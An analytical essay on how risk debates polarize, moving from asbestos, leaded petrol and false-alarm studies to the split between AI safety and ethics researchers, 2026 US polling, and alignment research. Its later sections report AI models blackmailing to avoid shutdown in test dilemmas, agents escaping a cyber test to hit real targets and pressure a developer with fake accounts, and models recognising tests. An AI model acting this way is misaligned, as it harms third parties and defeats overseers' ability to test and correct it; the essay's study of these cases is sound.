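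A British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers. Britain introduced dust controls in 1931 but did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999. The president of one American manufacturer wrote privately in 1935 that the less anyone said about asbestos, the better off the companies would be. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, the consequences include hundreds of thousands of deaths from mesothelioma.

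Leaded petrol caused only a short public argument. In 1924 workers making the lead additive at a refinery in New Jersey began to hallucinate, and five died. The manufacturer suspended sales, and in May 1925 the US Surgeon General called a conference, where the physiologist Yandell Henderson and the physician Alice Hamilton warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. After about seven months of work, a committee of experts found no good grounds for a ban but asked the government to pay for further studies, because harm might take years to appear.

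The government did not pay for them. For most of the next forty years, the leading research came from a laboratory funded by the companies that made and sold the additive. The United States ended the sale of leaded petrol for cars in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021.

The leaded gasoline debate began much like the one over recombinant DNA, with a pause, a conference and a quick agreement among experts. But the NIH then paid for tests of recombinant DNA and critics kept questioning the results, whereas almost nobody outside the industry checked the claims about lead. Closing the debate in 1926 was dangerous because research on the hazards was no longer independent.

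Later conflict over lead both helped and hurt safety. In 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman linked the lead in children's milk teeth to lower intelligence scores, which strengthened the case for removing it from petrol. In 1991 two researchers who had served as expert witnesses for the lead industry accused him of misconduct. His university cleared him after he had spent years defending himself. He later co-wrote the chapter on leaded petrol in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*.

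The insecticide DDT followed a similar course. Lin (2013), in *Prometheus Reimagined*, writes that biologists raised concerns from the start but that the United States banned it only after three decades of widespread use. Most of that delay came before Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* made DDT a national controversy in 1962, and the ban followed ten years later.

These histories show that a hazard can kill people when there is little public conflict over it, but not that this is usual, because the European Environment Agency chose cases in which people had ignored warnings and suffered for it. A hazard that officials dealt with quietly and well would not have qualified. The agency's *Twelve late lessons* also describes what each case study had to cover, including when the first credible warning came and what regulators did about it. The case studies did not have to rate how divided people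 were.

The agency's own diagnosis suggests that hazard research is less decisive than the hypothesis assumes. The European Environment Agency's *Science for precautionary decision-making* quotes the first volume's conclusion that a lack of political will seemed to matter more than a lack of trusted information. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *More late lessons from early warnings* repeats the agency's complaint that some companies hid or ignored evidence and that some scientists played down risks. If so, a loud dispute could improve safety without producing new science, by making a known hazard harder to ignore.

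### Four genuine false alarms out of 88

The case for loud disputes would be weaker if most alarms were false. When preparing the first volume, the agency's editors asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precautions but received none they considered suitable. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, searched properly for such examples, and Hansen and Tickner presented the results in the second volume.

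They collected 88 cases that other writers had described as overregulation. A case counted as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67 percent or more, that the risk was not real. They relied first on international scientific reviews, then on national ones, and on individual studies only where neither existed.

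| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Alarm but no regulation | 11 | Measles vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three genuine false alarms concerned irradiated food, a maize disease and swine flu. In 1976 the American government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came. About 40 million people received the vaccine before officials stopped the campaign after reports of a rare nerve disorder, including six deaths by mid-December. Polarization did not cause this mistake, because President Gerald Ford's scientific advisers had voted unanimously for the campaign, and an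 earlier committee had barely discussed one member's suggestion to make the vaccine but store it until an epidemic appeared.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. But the low figure depends heavily on their definitions. Of the 64 cases they class as real, unsettled or false, 32 are unsettled. If all 32 proved real, four of the 64 would be false alarms, or about 6 percent. If all 32 proved harmless, the share would be 56 percent. The true share is presumably somewhere in between, but the review provides little basis for narrowing the range.

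Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the researchers had also been too quick to call risks real. He said they sometimes treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and statistical associations as proven causes, which could make even a nonexistent risk look real. Cambridge Network also criticised the definition of a false positive. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort some cases differently, and they published the whole list so that people could check it.

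Both of their entries on GM crops show the problem. One lists "genetically modified organisms" as a single unsettled case, although the label covers a variety of products. The other lists the danger of Bt maize to monarch butterflies as unsettled, although the American studies had already put it very low.

Counting only false alarms that led a regulator to act leaves out some of the most harmful ones. Governments never restricted the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella, so the scare that it caused autism does not count. But many British parents refused the vaccine, and measles infected hundreds of people around Swansea in 2012 and 2013.

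A different selection produced a much higher share of false alarms. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of a book by the sociologist Allan Mazur, reports that Mazur studied 31 public warnings about health from 1948 to 1971 and judged 18 valid and 13 mistaken. Warnings were more often right when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than from officials or campaigners. The amount of publicity a warning received made no difference to how often it was right.

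Mazur's findings count against the idea that the loudest critics are the best guides to hidden hazards. But campaigners who are often wrong may still find a danger that nobody else was looking for, as with StarLink maize, so his results support checking alarms quickly more than they support ignoring them.

### What would a better test need?

Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, solved part of the selection problem. They searched for every list of risks that researchers had published in English about America or Europe since 1970, and collected nearly 12,000 entries. They removed a few that no government could regulate and merged duplicates, which left 2,878 risks. They drew 100 of these at random and scored how strictly America and Europe had regulated each one in every year from 1970 to 2004. They found no significant difference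 on average, and some evidence of a modest shift towards stricter European rules after about 1990.

Drawing up and scoring such a sample took a sizeable team about two years. The scores measured how strict the rules were, not whether anyone was safer or how polarized the debates were. The list came mainly from academic studies of risk, so it cannot include a hazard that no researcher or survey respondent had thought of.

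To test whether debates that split early did worse on safety, one group of researchers would need to date each split using only documents written at the time. A second group would score each technology's safety record without seeing those dates. The researchers would also need to record how dangerous each technology looked before people took sides, and who controlled it, so that they could compare similar cases. Obscure risks would be more useful than famous ones, because it would be hard to find scorers who don't already know the history of a famous dispute. Anyone qualified to judge the safety record of GM crops, for example, already knows about the dispute over them.

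The sample would have to be large. Suppose an important hazard goes unstudied in 30 percent of debates that don't split early and in 50 percent of those that do. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, researchers would need about 93 debates of each kind. If only one risk in twenty splits early, a random sample would need about 1,860 risks to include 93 that did. Researchers would do better to search for early splits and match each one with a similar risk that didn't split early.

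Nobody seems to have run such a test. In 2013 Wiener and colleagues described plans to study a smaller random sample of 30 risks in more depth, partly to test competing explanations for why governments regulate as they do. Such a study could help explain differences in the rules, but 30 risks would be too few to detect even the large effect in this example.

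## How far has the AI risk debate split into camps?

People can now judge how safe recombinant DNA turned out to be, but AI is changing too quickly for anyone to do the same. But it is possible to check whether researchers, the public, or political and business leaders have already split into camps that each hold a set of positions and distrust the other side's evidence.

### AI ethics and AI safety

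In an open letter published in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, asked AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed the letter. Some researchers who also wanted to protect people from AI attacked it. According to *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024), these critics thought the letter focused too much on speculative dangers and ignored harm that AI companies were already causing.

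The dispute drew attention to an older division. "AI ethics" usually refers to work on problems such as biased hiring software and the mistreatment of workers, and "AI safety" to work on keeping powerful systems under human control, which includes most alignment research. Bristow and colleagues point out that both names mislead, because preventing human extinction is an ethical goal and biased police software is a safety problem for the people it affects.

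Bristow and colleagues argue that the division between AI safety and AI ethics researchers is a false binary. Both communities want regulation, distrust technology companies and fear that design mistakes made now will be hard to undo. Members of each also disagree among themselves about whether AI will soon do most paid work, whether companies profit from talk of extinction, and whether it is dangerous to let anyone download a powerful model. Bristow and colleagues find that the communities differ most over how likely an AI system is to escape human control. Safety researchers also tend to give equal weight to everyone's interests, including those of future generations, while ethics researchers give priority to people who are already disadvantaged.

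This is a good argument that two labels cannot describe every researcher, but camps can exist without including everybody. Bristow and colleagues do not measure how well a researcher's answer to one question predicts their answer to another. They also document a good deal of distrust. Some ethics researchers trace the concern with extinction to eugenics, and some safety researchers have dismissed work on bias as "pet issues".

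In 2025 Severin Field reported that the survey answers of 111 AI experts clustered around two views, AI as a tool that people can control and AI as an agent that they cannot. Yet 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The optimists and pessimists in that survey were closer together than the public argument suggests. Among those who thought superhuman AI was more likely to turn out well than badly, 48 percent still gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction.

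Evidence about the main factual disagreement has since started to arrive. In July 2026 OpenAI agents meant to be confined to a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in makes it harder to call loss of control purely hypothetical, though it was far less severe than extinction. If researchers who had thought the danger negligible did not become more worried afterwards, that would suggest polarization rather than ordinary disagreement, but nobody seems to have questioned the same researchers before and after.

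### How separate are the two literatures?

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. They used a language model to remove irrelevant matches, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

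Each paper's score was the share of its matching terms that came from the safety list, so a paper with three safety terms and one ethics term would score 0.75. Roytburg and Miller called a paper pure safety if it scored 1, pure ethics if it scored 0, and mixed if it scored anything in between. They classified each author in the same way, using the combined scores of that author's papers.

| Group | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed |
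|---|---|---|---|
| All 6,442 papers | 44.6% | 45.9% | 9.5% |
| The 4,564 authors with at least two papers | 27.0% | 22.0% | 51.0% |

Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 percent of co-authorship links joined people on the same side. If authors had ignored the division, about half of the links would have done so. The links between the sides also depended on a small group of authors. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 200 best-connected authors, the share of links within a side rose to 89.7 percent.

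But it is unclear what happened to the mixed authors, who make up half of the group. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5 percent of safety authors' links and 68.2 percent of ethics authors' links stayed on their own side. For every link between the sides, that means about 2.77 links within safety and 2.14 within ethics. The overall share is then

(2.77 + 2.14) ÷ (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) ≈ 0.831

This matches the published 83.1 percent without including a third group, so Roytburg and Miller seem either to have left out links to mixed authors or to have assigned each mixed author to one side. If they left those links out, the figure describes the network without the people most likely to connect the two sides.

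Specialists who have no quarrel also often work separately; heart surgeons, for example, seldom write papers with dermatologists. Co-authorship data cannot show whether either ethics or safety researchers disbelieve the other group's experiments. Because the figure pools six years, it also cannot show whether the 2023 letter made the separation worse. The evidence fits a division of labour among most researchers, with something closer to camps among the most outspoken.

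### People who fit neither side

The investor Marc Andreessen rejects the caution of both communities. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) he wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", because AI could prevent deaths from disease and accidents. He treated the two communities as a single opponent, listing "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the names for what he called a campaign to demoralise society, although researchers in the two communities often criticise each other.

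The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree with Andreessen about regulation and with many safety researchers about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. "To view AI as normal is not to understate its impact," they wrote in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI to electricity. They expect AI's effects to spread over decades because organisations change slowly. Rapid progress in what AI can do is therefore weaker evidence against their forecast than it might seem, since much of the forecast is about how quickly people will adopt it.

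Other researchers accept that extinction is possible but think it gets too much attention. In the 2023 essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues called extinction "an extremely unlikely scenario", partly because AI depends on people for electricity and computer chips. They feared that discussing it would distract regulators from surveillance, disinformation and military misuse, but they wanted some research on it to continue. They also said in advance what would make the danger more credible, which people in a camp seldom do, and gave fully automated mines, power stations and chip factories as examples.

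Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the argument that discussing existential risk from AI distracts people from the harms AI already causes. In their experiments, published in 2025 with more than 10,000 participants, people who read about existential risk did not become less concerned about present harms. The result is reassuring about the public, but it is weaker evidence about legislators and funders, whose time and money are limited.

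### Do Democrats and Republicans disagree about the danger?

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) found that 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Thirty percent wanted American companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down. Only 9 percent opposed making companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

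Other polls allow a comparison by party. An online poll commissioned by Politico surveyed 2,064 adults from 13 to 15 September (The Express Tribune, 2026, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*; Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC surveyed 2,140 adults later that month (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) gives figures from 18 to 21 September, and Pew Research Center (2026) asked in June about American leadership in AI.

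| View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 70%* | 60%* | 10 | The Express Tribune |
| Development should pause | 58%* | 44%* | 14 | The Express Tribune |
| Development should continue, for its benefits | 28%* | 40%* | 12 | Landymore |
| AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 | YouGov |
| AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 | Labow |
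| Being the world leader in AI is important | 34% | 54% | 20 | Pew Research Center |

*People who voted for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in 2024.

Landymore concludes that Americans largely agree the threat is real but are split on how to tackle it. The Politico figures support the first claim better than the second. The gap between Harris and Trump voters is only four points wider on pausing than on the danger, and chance could easily produce that difference if each group had about 700 people. YouGov's question about how serious the risks are produced the widest gap in the table. Majorities of both Harris and Trump voters see a real possibility of disaster, but Democrats and Republicans differ about the danger as well as the response.

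Competition with China is a distinct source of division. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, reports that 63 percent of Politico's respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split over whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind. Labow found that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to keep AI under human control, but that they disagreed about competing with other countries. *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* (Fox News, 2026) describes a May poll in which six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI rules with other countries and six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone.

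None of these results shows how many people would accept a slowdown if China agreed to one too. A pollster could find out by asking half the respondents about a slowdown by America alone and the other half about one joined by China. If the parties gave similar answers to the second question, fear of China would explain much of their disagreement on the first.

The parties may also be moving apart. In a poll from late May and early June, YouGov (2026) found that 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of five points. By late September, the gap in Labow's figures was 22 points. The two pollsters used different samples and wording, so part of the change may not be real. But President Trump publicly resisted a slowdown in September, and Kahan's experiments on nanotechnology suggest how people could learn from such a signal which side they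 are supposed to be on.

Partisanship already seems to affect trust in regulators. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (February 2026) reported that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans that the government could regulate AI effectively. Democrats usually favour regulation more than Republicans do, so the obvious explanation is that a Republican was now running the government.

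For now, the public is not split into camps. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that only about half of each party's supporters think their own party would handle AI better, and roughly three in ten trust neither. Two-thirds of adults disapprove of how Trump has handled AI. *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (Political Wire, 2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters thought both his administration and Congress were taking the risks too lightly. Many people also combine hopes and fears that opposing camps would not share. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reports optimism about scientific advances alongside a wish to slow development without stopping it.

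### The arguments among leaders in 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and accused leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly supported him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a blunder or "fear marketing", since Anthropic was about to sell shares in a sale that could value it at $2 trillion.

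The marketing theory does not easily explain why the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who does not work for Anthropic, had been giving similar estimates for years. A warning can be both sincere and profitable, however, and evidence about Anthropic's motives cannot show whether Hubinger's estimate is right. In Politico's poll, about half of Americans thought AI leaders believed their own warnings, and 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing.

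Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay calling on the top American AI companies to cooperate on slowing development. Landymore reports that two of Amodei's competitors, Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea. Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, proposed a ban on superintelligence.

Trump opposed a slowdown because he feared China would gain an advantage, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). He has said that the United States "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world". The concern about rivals was not purely Republican at first, since President Biden, a Democrat, also wanted to keep AI technology from adversaries such as China, according to Pew Research Center.

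Political funding over AI in the 2026 midterm elections divided more by policy than by party. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included Andreessen's investment firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Both groups set up separate committees to help Democrats and Republicans. This gave politicians in each party a reason to join either side, which may have slowed a partisan split over AI policy even as the two groups fought each other.

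The leaders do not form two camps either. In September, Altman endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown, although OpenAI's president and Anthropic had funded opposing sides in the midterm campaign. Alliances that change from one question to the next suggest that people are still answering each question separately. The US president's position is the most likely to become a party line, because Republican politicians who break with him face a political risk that rival executives do not.

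### Labels that tie questions together

Some common terms in the debate make separate questions look like one. The last column lists positions that a person could consistently hold but that the term obscures.

| Label | Questions it runs together | A position it hides |
|---|---|---|
| "Doomer" | Is superintelligence coming soon? Could people control it? Would a slowdown help? | The danger is severe, but a slowdown by one country would make it worse |
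| "Hype" | Do AI products work as advertised? Could later systems be dangerous? Do companies profit from warnings? | Companies exaggerate their products and the danger is still real |
| "The race with China" | Is China close behind? Would it continue if America slowed? Does being ahead make anyone safer? | China is close behind and would agree to mutual limits |
| "Ethics" and "safety" | Which harms matter most? How likely is loss of control? Whose research deserves money? | Loss of control is likely, and biased software deserves more funding too |

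The label "doomer" is especially misleading for people who work on the problem from inside the industry. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without better alignment, and thinks most people could then die. He wrote this around the time he joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee. The label "hype" also causes confusion, because a critic who exposes a misleading product demonstration may seem to have refuted a warning about future systems, although the two claims need different evidence.

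Labow reports that eight in ten adults want the government to make human control of AI a priority, but they may not all mean the same thing by it. Someone could let AI drive a car and still refuse to let it govern a society. Someone could also predict that people will hand such decisions to AI without recommending that they do.

AI researchers often exchange estimates of "p(doom)", the probability of catastrophe, and even these numbers can work like labels. Hubinger's figure was for extinction within a decade, whereas Amodei's 25 percent was for things going "really, really badly". As Axios notes, "doom" covers several different events, including people using AI to make biological weapons and AI systems escaping control. The distinction between misuse and loss of control matters to the public, since 52 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents worried more about people using AI to harm humanity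 and 33 percent about AI agents acting on their own.

Two people can give the same estimate of extinction risk for different reasons. Suppose one researcher is certain that superintelligence will arrive within twenty years and thinks it would have a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. Another gives it only a 10 percent chance of arriving by then but is certain that it would kill everyone. Both would put the chance of extinction from superintelligence that arrives in that period at 10 percent. If a breakthrough convinced them both that superintelligence was about to arrive, the first researcher's estimate would stay at 10 percent and the second's would rise to 100 percent.

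## What would keep questions about AI alignment open to inquiry?

Researchers needed about two years to measure the danger of Bt pollen to monarchs, and farmers were still planting much the same maize when the work ended. AI models change faster than that. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, published reviews on 20 October and 5 November 2026 of the risks from models that Anthropic had in July. By early December Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which Lindsey (2026) describes in *Interpretability team priorities update* as much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Testers often look for misbehaviour in that reasoning, so a method that worked in July may already work less well.

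Outsiders also have trouble getting the evidence. Campaigners could buy taco shells in a supermarket and send them to a laboratory, but they can't get a company's internal records that way. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up the company's own research. Anthropic gave METR extensive access but then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster.

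Finally, some of the harms people fear from AI could not be undone. The biologists at Asilomar let most experiments resume and expected to correct their rules as they learned, which works only if people can still correct a mistake after making it. People have good reason to accept that approach for AI if they expect failures to be small and recoverable, and to reject it if they think humans could permanently lose control of a powerful system. How far the lesson of Asilomar applies to AI therefore depends partly on whether AI failures would be recoverable, which is itself in dispute.

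These differences limit analogies but don't make them useless. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Critics of the comparison point out that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware, while AI is software with uses throughout the economy. Hatz replies that much of the comparison's value doesn't depend on close similarity. It can supply useful concepts. For example, researchers combined models of arms races and patent races and found that spending on safety can increase risk if it encourages companies to release immature systems sooner. The comparison can also provide warnings, such as the Soviet Union's rejection of the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. The Soviets apparently rejected it because it looked like a way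 to preserve American dominance. Ambitious proposals for AI are also easier to raise because governments once seriously discussed such a plan.

Nobody can estimate from an analogy how likely an AI system is to escape control. Hatz reviewed only works that found the nuclear comparison instructive, and she classified how writers used it but did not assess whether it led to better policy. The histories of recombinant DNA, GM crops, nanotechnology and geoengineering have the same limits. They can suggest practices to try with AI, but evidence that those practices work has to come mostly from AI itself.

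### Does alignment training carry over to new situations?

Developers train a model on examples of good behaviour and hope that it will generalise, meaning that it will also behave well in situations the examples didn't cover. In a public argument, the question easily becomes "Does alignment training work?" Someone who says yes sounds like a defender of the AI companies, and someone who says no sounds like a "doomer". Both could cite *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) to support their answer.

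Anthropic reported in 2025 that models from several companies sometimes did harmful things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to train this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often it misbehaved in three tests that gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

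The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 dilemmas similar to those in the test, in which an AI had behaved well, but misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for behaving well, it fell to about 3 percent, and with nearly three times as much training text it fell to about 1 percent. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. The researchers warn that such training can therefore hide a problem by making the test for it unreliable.

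The researchers then tried examples in which a person faces a dilemma and the AI only gives advice. These look much less like the test, but the model improved as much with one twenty-eighth of the text and did better in the audits. The quality of the advice was crucial. When the researchers skipped having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 percent.

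The broad question thus breaks into narrower ones with different answers.

| Claim | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training on cases like the test improves the test score | The three fictional dilemmas | True, especially when examples include reasons |
| That improvement carries over to other situations | Separate automated audits | Not in these experiments |
| Training on very different cases can carry over | The dilemmas and the audits, after training on advice | True in these experiments |
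| The benefit survives later training | Repeated tests of a smaller model during further training | True in these experiments |
| The model behaves as well when it can affect real people | Incidents and realistic tests | Disputed |

In December, Lindsey, who studies what happens inside models (interpretability) at Anthropic, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". He reported that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This does not contradict the May results, because training can generalise in some experiments and still fail often. Only someone who treated the question as a test of loyalty would see the two statements as a change of sides.

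Differences in earlier training may explain why the results vary. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical alignment training and found that they could adopt different values depending on which documents they had learned from beforehand. More encouragingly, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop remedies for ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The best remedies also worked on a test the agents had not trained against, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

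In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on a cybersecurity test of Claude Mythos 5. The model was supposed to retrieve data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about the most important point, which is whether training improved the models or they became better at recognising tests.

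If training explains the good behaviour, a newer model should still behave well when it doesn't recognise that it is being tested, whereas it should behave worse if awareness of the test is the explanation. Researchers can check this by trying to suppress the internal signals that a model uses to recognise a test. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and found somewhat more misbehaviour in some cases. The method is imperfect, since suppressing those signals may also disturb something else in the model.

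The number of runs matters too. If a newer model behaved perfectly in 43 runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 7 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. To show at the same confidence level that the rate was below one in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 runs without a failure, and even that result would apply only to situations like the ones they tested.

### Finding where arguments fork

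A crux is a specific claim on which a person's wider position depends, such as the claim that newer models behave well only because they recognise tests. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the points where whole arguments about AI risk diverge. They used language models to break down statements by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into definitions, current facts, forecasts, causal claims and values. They then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments in pairs and looked for the disagreements that would remain even if all the others were resolved.

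On existential risk, about 40 percent of these root disagreements concerned causes, 26 percent forecasts, 19 percent current facts and 11 percent values. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and thinks that good AI systems could contain the damage done by bad ones, while Yampolskiy expects AI systems to modify themselves and thinks that people would get no second chance. On AI companions, only about a quarter of the opposing pairs really contradicted each other, partly because people meant different things by "a genuine relationship."

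The evidence comes from one podcast, and its guests may talk more about technology than about values. Koçak and colleagues tried to correct for this by having the language models infer unstated premises. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but inferring what a speaker left out still requires judgment. A stated argument also may not be a person's real reason for holding a view.

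A disagreement about causes may also not be testable soon. Researchers can already check whether training generalises to a new set of dilemmas, but not whether good AI systems would defeat a hostile superintelligence, because none exists. Koçak and colleagues suggest that mapping a dispute may help observers more than the people arguing. They also warn that disagreements about causes and forecasts could become conflicts over identity, which would make them harder to resolve. Naming a crux is most clearly useful when someone can then test it, as the monarch researchers did.

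### When opponents work together

Adversarial collaboration, in which opponents run a study together, has settled at least one well-known dispute. Daniel Kahneman had reported that day-to-day happiness stopped rising above a certain income, while the psychologist Matthew Killingsworth had found that it kept rising. The two reanalysed Killingsworth's data, with Barbara Mellers as facilitator, and reported in 2023 that happiness levelled off only among the least happy people.

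In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad, by 2100. The concerned group, all specialists in relevant fields, put the chance at 20 percent. The sceptical group, mostly forecasters with a record of accurate predictions, put it at 0.12 percent. Participants spent weeks discussing the evidence and looking for questions that could be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds.

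Neither group moved much towards the other. One of the best cruxes they found was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. The groups' forecasts for the distant future were much closer. The sceptics put the chance that AI would have some very bad effect on humanity within a thousand years at 30 percent, and the concerned group put it at 40 percent. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon AI would become powerful enough to do such harm.

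The project largely failed to produce agreement, but it did show what the two groups disagreed about. Koçak and colleagues point out that both the project and their podcast study found the dispute to be mainly about causes and forecasts. This match between the studies is useful because people have more chance to reveal hidden values in weeks of discussion than in an interview.

Later events have tested some of the participants' assumptions about AI progress. In 2022 the same institute had asked a larger group how likely an AI system was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The accurate forecasters' average estimate was 2.3 percent and the specialists' was 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups had been too cautious, but the institute found that people with better short-term forecasts did not hold consistently different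 views about extinction. In 2025 it also started a panel of several hundred experts, whom it planned to question every month for three years. Such surveys could show whether people change their forecasts when evidence arrives.

The disagreement over Mythos 5 is a better subject for joint work than the fate of humanity by 2100. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have already published separate reports on the same incident. They could agree on a new test, write down what each explanation predicts, and then let a third group run the test. Even a result that satisfied neither side would narrow the possible explanations.

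### Checking what companies say about risk

Outsiders can check a company's claim about risk only if the company divides the claim into parts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) does this for the danger that its models might pursue harmful aims of their own. It contains eight main claims, so a critic can reject one and accept the rest. Two of them are that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that Anthropic would probably prevent serious harm from known problems. The report also lists ways the assessment could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

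Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their reason for agreeing will weaken as models become more capable, even if Anthropic still concludes that the risk is low.

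This review was fairly light because it relied only on an internal version of Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any of the text, though METR says Anthropic redacted nothing and that no conclusion changed. Anthropic has since accepted closer scrutiny. According to Akinai Kanehiro's Japanese news report (2026), from October it gave six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, and it could not veto publication of their risk analysis.

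The next reviews show why access alone isn't enough. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but they thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. The public cannot fully check that judgment because Anthropic could still redact confidential information, though METR could disclose when redactions affected its conclusions. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so more than one group of experts should see it.

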